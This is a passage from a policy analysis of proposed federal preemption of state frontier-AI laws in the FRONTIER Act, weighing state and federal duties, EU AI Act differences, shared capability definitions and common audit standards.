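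In other ways the July text reaches further than the draft did. It has no end date, and it defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size, while the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations. Section 9 would therefore bar Massachusetts from requiring Company B to publish a safety plan for its model, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, even though federal law would require nothing from the company. More models would fall into this gap each time the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold. Limiting the clause to developers that the bill regulates would close the gap.

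Timing would leave another gap. Section 9 has no start date, so it would take effect when the bill became law. The federal duty to publish a framework would begin a year later, and the Commerce Department would have up to 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. During those months, no state could demand a report and there might be no federal office ready to receive one, though emergencies would still go to the police.

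The clause stops states from adopting or enforcing a law that imposes "new substantive obligations", a phrase that is also ambiguous. "New" could mean any obligation beyond those in the federal act, or only those that states create after it passes. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so it would survive under the second reading. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan described the clause as aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and the word "enforce" suggests that existing laws are included. Still, a developer that took down its Californian framework the day after the federal act passed would be taking a risk.

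### The argument over one national rule

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, among the June draft's supporters. OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but has long preferred a federal framework. Trahan argued for the June draft by saying it would turn the leading state rules into national ones (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026), which would help people in the 47 states without such a law.

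Trevor Wagener, chief economist at the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, Broadband Breakfast reports. About $561 billion of that, or 94%, is extra tax revenue. Wagener assumes that AI would spread faster without state laws, that faster adoption would raise productivity, and that the government would tax the gains.

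The figure is very weak evidence of what the frontier laws cost. It measures federal revenue, not companies' compliance costs, and it rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. CCIA published it in November 2025, before New York or Illinois had a frontier law, and its count of 131 state AI laws enacted that year covers every kind of AI law. SB 53's heavier duties apply to a handful of companies with over $500 million in revenue. A yearly framework from those companies seems unlikely to noticeably slow AI adoption across the economy.

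CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument about definitions. Keith reports that Schruers worried at the December panel that states could define AI products differently, and that small businesses would bear the heaviest costs and might leave some states. This concern fits chatbot and privacy laws, but so far it fits frontier laws poorly because the three states share their definitions and mostly exempt small companies.

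State lawmakers object that they would lose powers they may soon need. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that the industry would "weaponize" it in court against other state measures. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a ceiling. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at the December panel. Their objection applies more strongly to the July text, which would bar state rules permanently.

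Bullock accepts more of the case for federal regulation than they do. He argues that only the federal government has the staff and experience to run a complex auditing program, and that it needs to start building that capacity before a crisis. He would accept a one-for-one trade in which states gave up their laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting in return for strong federal versions. He was most concerned that the June draft would block the laws states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, which he expects to be stronger as the risks become harder to deny.

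The FRONTIER Act's three subject areas come close to that trade, but a permanent bar also rules out every future state law in those areas. Since Congress has not yet passed any frontier law, it might take years to strengthen a weak one. An end date would give Congress a reason to return to the subject. A bar with an end date seems a better compromise than either a permanent bar or no federal law.

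Trahan's November proposal answers the objection differently, by letting stronger state laws stand. Butler similarly wants Congress to match the best state protections and courts to set aside a state rule only where it directly conflicts with the federal one.

It is hard to decide which law is stronger. New York can fine a repeat offender $3 million for a violation that the company corrects the same day, while the maximum under the July federal bill is $1 million. If the violation goes uncorrected for a week, the federal maximum rises to $7 million. SB 53 gives companies longer to report incidents than the federal bill does, but it requires a framework from a retailer with high revenue and modest AI spending, which the bill would not. A court might compare whole statutes and keep or discard all of SB 53, or it might compare them clause by clause and keep only some parts, and companies would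 not know which parts until it ruled. Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by listing the state provisions that survive or by letting one official decide.

A floor would also leave most of the duplication in place. Company A would still need the audit required by Illinois and the ownership statement required by New York. The floor would mainly benefit residents of states without a frontier law and companies in California, which could probably stop tracking a separate 15-day deadline.

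Democrats will control both chambers in January, but they can't pass a federal floor alone if Trump opposes it. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 votes if every member votes, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. None of the panelists in December was confident that Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within a year.

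### What preemption can't do about Europe

Congress can displace California's law but not the EU's. If it passed the strictest possible ceiling on state rules, Company B would still be in the EU's top tier and have no frontier duties at home. Company A would still have to assess manipulation, file a Model Report and let the AI Office test its model. American companies would have one fewer set of rules to compare with the EU's, but the most important differences, those between US and EU rules, would remain, because the state laws already resemble each other far more than any of them resembles the AI Act.

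A federal law could make an agreement with Europe easier to reach. The Commission would have one counterpart with the power to write rules, in the Commerce Department, instead of an emergency office in California, a financial regulator in New York and an emergency agency in Illinois. But the July text gives the Under Secretary no mandate to negotiate with foreign regulators or accept their filings.

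The bill would reduce one risk of a transatlantic contradiction. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's section on emergency orders. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a letter under export law to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. Under the bill, a provisional order based on imminent catastrophic risk would lapse after 45 days, and a final one after 90 days unless renewed on new findings. The protection is partial because the department could still act on other grounds, such as ordinary export policy.

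### A shared definition and common standards

A definition shared by the EU and the US would have to measure what a model can do, since that is what both care about. One design would keep training compute as a first filter, with a single agreed threshold. Developers of models above that threshold would run published tests for specific abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into networks unaided. A model that reached a set score on any test would be covered in every jurisdiction. A technical body would revise the tests every year, and each law would refer to the current version.

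This would give Company B one status across Europe and the United States instead of two. If its model scored well below the marks, the model would leave Europe's top tier. If the model scored above them, the company would gain duties in the United States that it does not have now.

The EU and California can each already review their definitions, and the June draft would have had the director of the federal AI testing center recommend updates every year from 2028. The FRONTIER Act's July text provides for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, but only to advise on licensing verifiers. Each of these bodies advises or decides for one government, and none is responsible for agreeing on a test with the others.

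The strongest objection to shared tests is that lawmakers in the EU and the US want to cover different risks. They could share tests for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for manipulation, which the American laws leave out, or for risks to fundamental rights, which are hard to measure by testing a model alone. The EU would have to keep its own list for those, and some models would be in the top tier only under EU rules.

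Compute would also still have to trigger the duties that begin before there is a model to test. A company whose model is near the threshold would have an incentive not to test thoroughly for dangerous abilities. Publishing the tests in detail might show attackers what to look for, while secret tests would have the same drawback as the classified benchmarks in Executive Order 14409.

Legislatures may also be unwilling to let an outside body update their definitions. A law that automatically adopts that body's future decisions gives it power over who must comply, and some state constitutions limit such arrangements. Each legislature could instead vote on every update, but the definitions would differ whenever one of them was late.

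Common standards for how audits are done would be easier, because the laws already leave room for them. Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and the FRONTIER Act would require nearly the same. Neither defines these for AI. Schruers suggested at the December panel that lawmakers draw on the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). If ISO published a standard for auditing frontier developers and the profession accepted it, one audit could satisfy both laws without an amendment to either. The EU AI Act presumes that a provider complies with a duty if it follows a harmonized European standard covering that duty, so European standards bodies could adopt the same text.

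However, ISO usually takes about three years to write a standard. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training run would be 125 times bigger by the time the standard came out. That growth would do less damage to a standard on how auditors sample records and avoid conflicts of interest than to one that specifies particular tests, which is a good reason to begin with audit procedure.

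Even with a standard, companies would still choose and pay their auditors, which Bullock expects will lead auditors in Illinois to compete to give companies the least trouble. A clear standard would make careless audits easier to spot, but someone with the power to punish them would still have to check, and Illinois has no licensing system for auditors.

Companies would also write much of the standards, since they employ many of the people who know how to test these models. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) describes a September paper in which the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warns of capture and "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from new competitors. The Center also notes that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights.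 If Europe accepted an international standard with that focus, it could end up with less protection than the AI Act now requires. European regulators could avoid this by adopting a common standard only for the risks it covers and keeping their own requirements for the rest.
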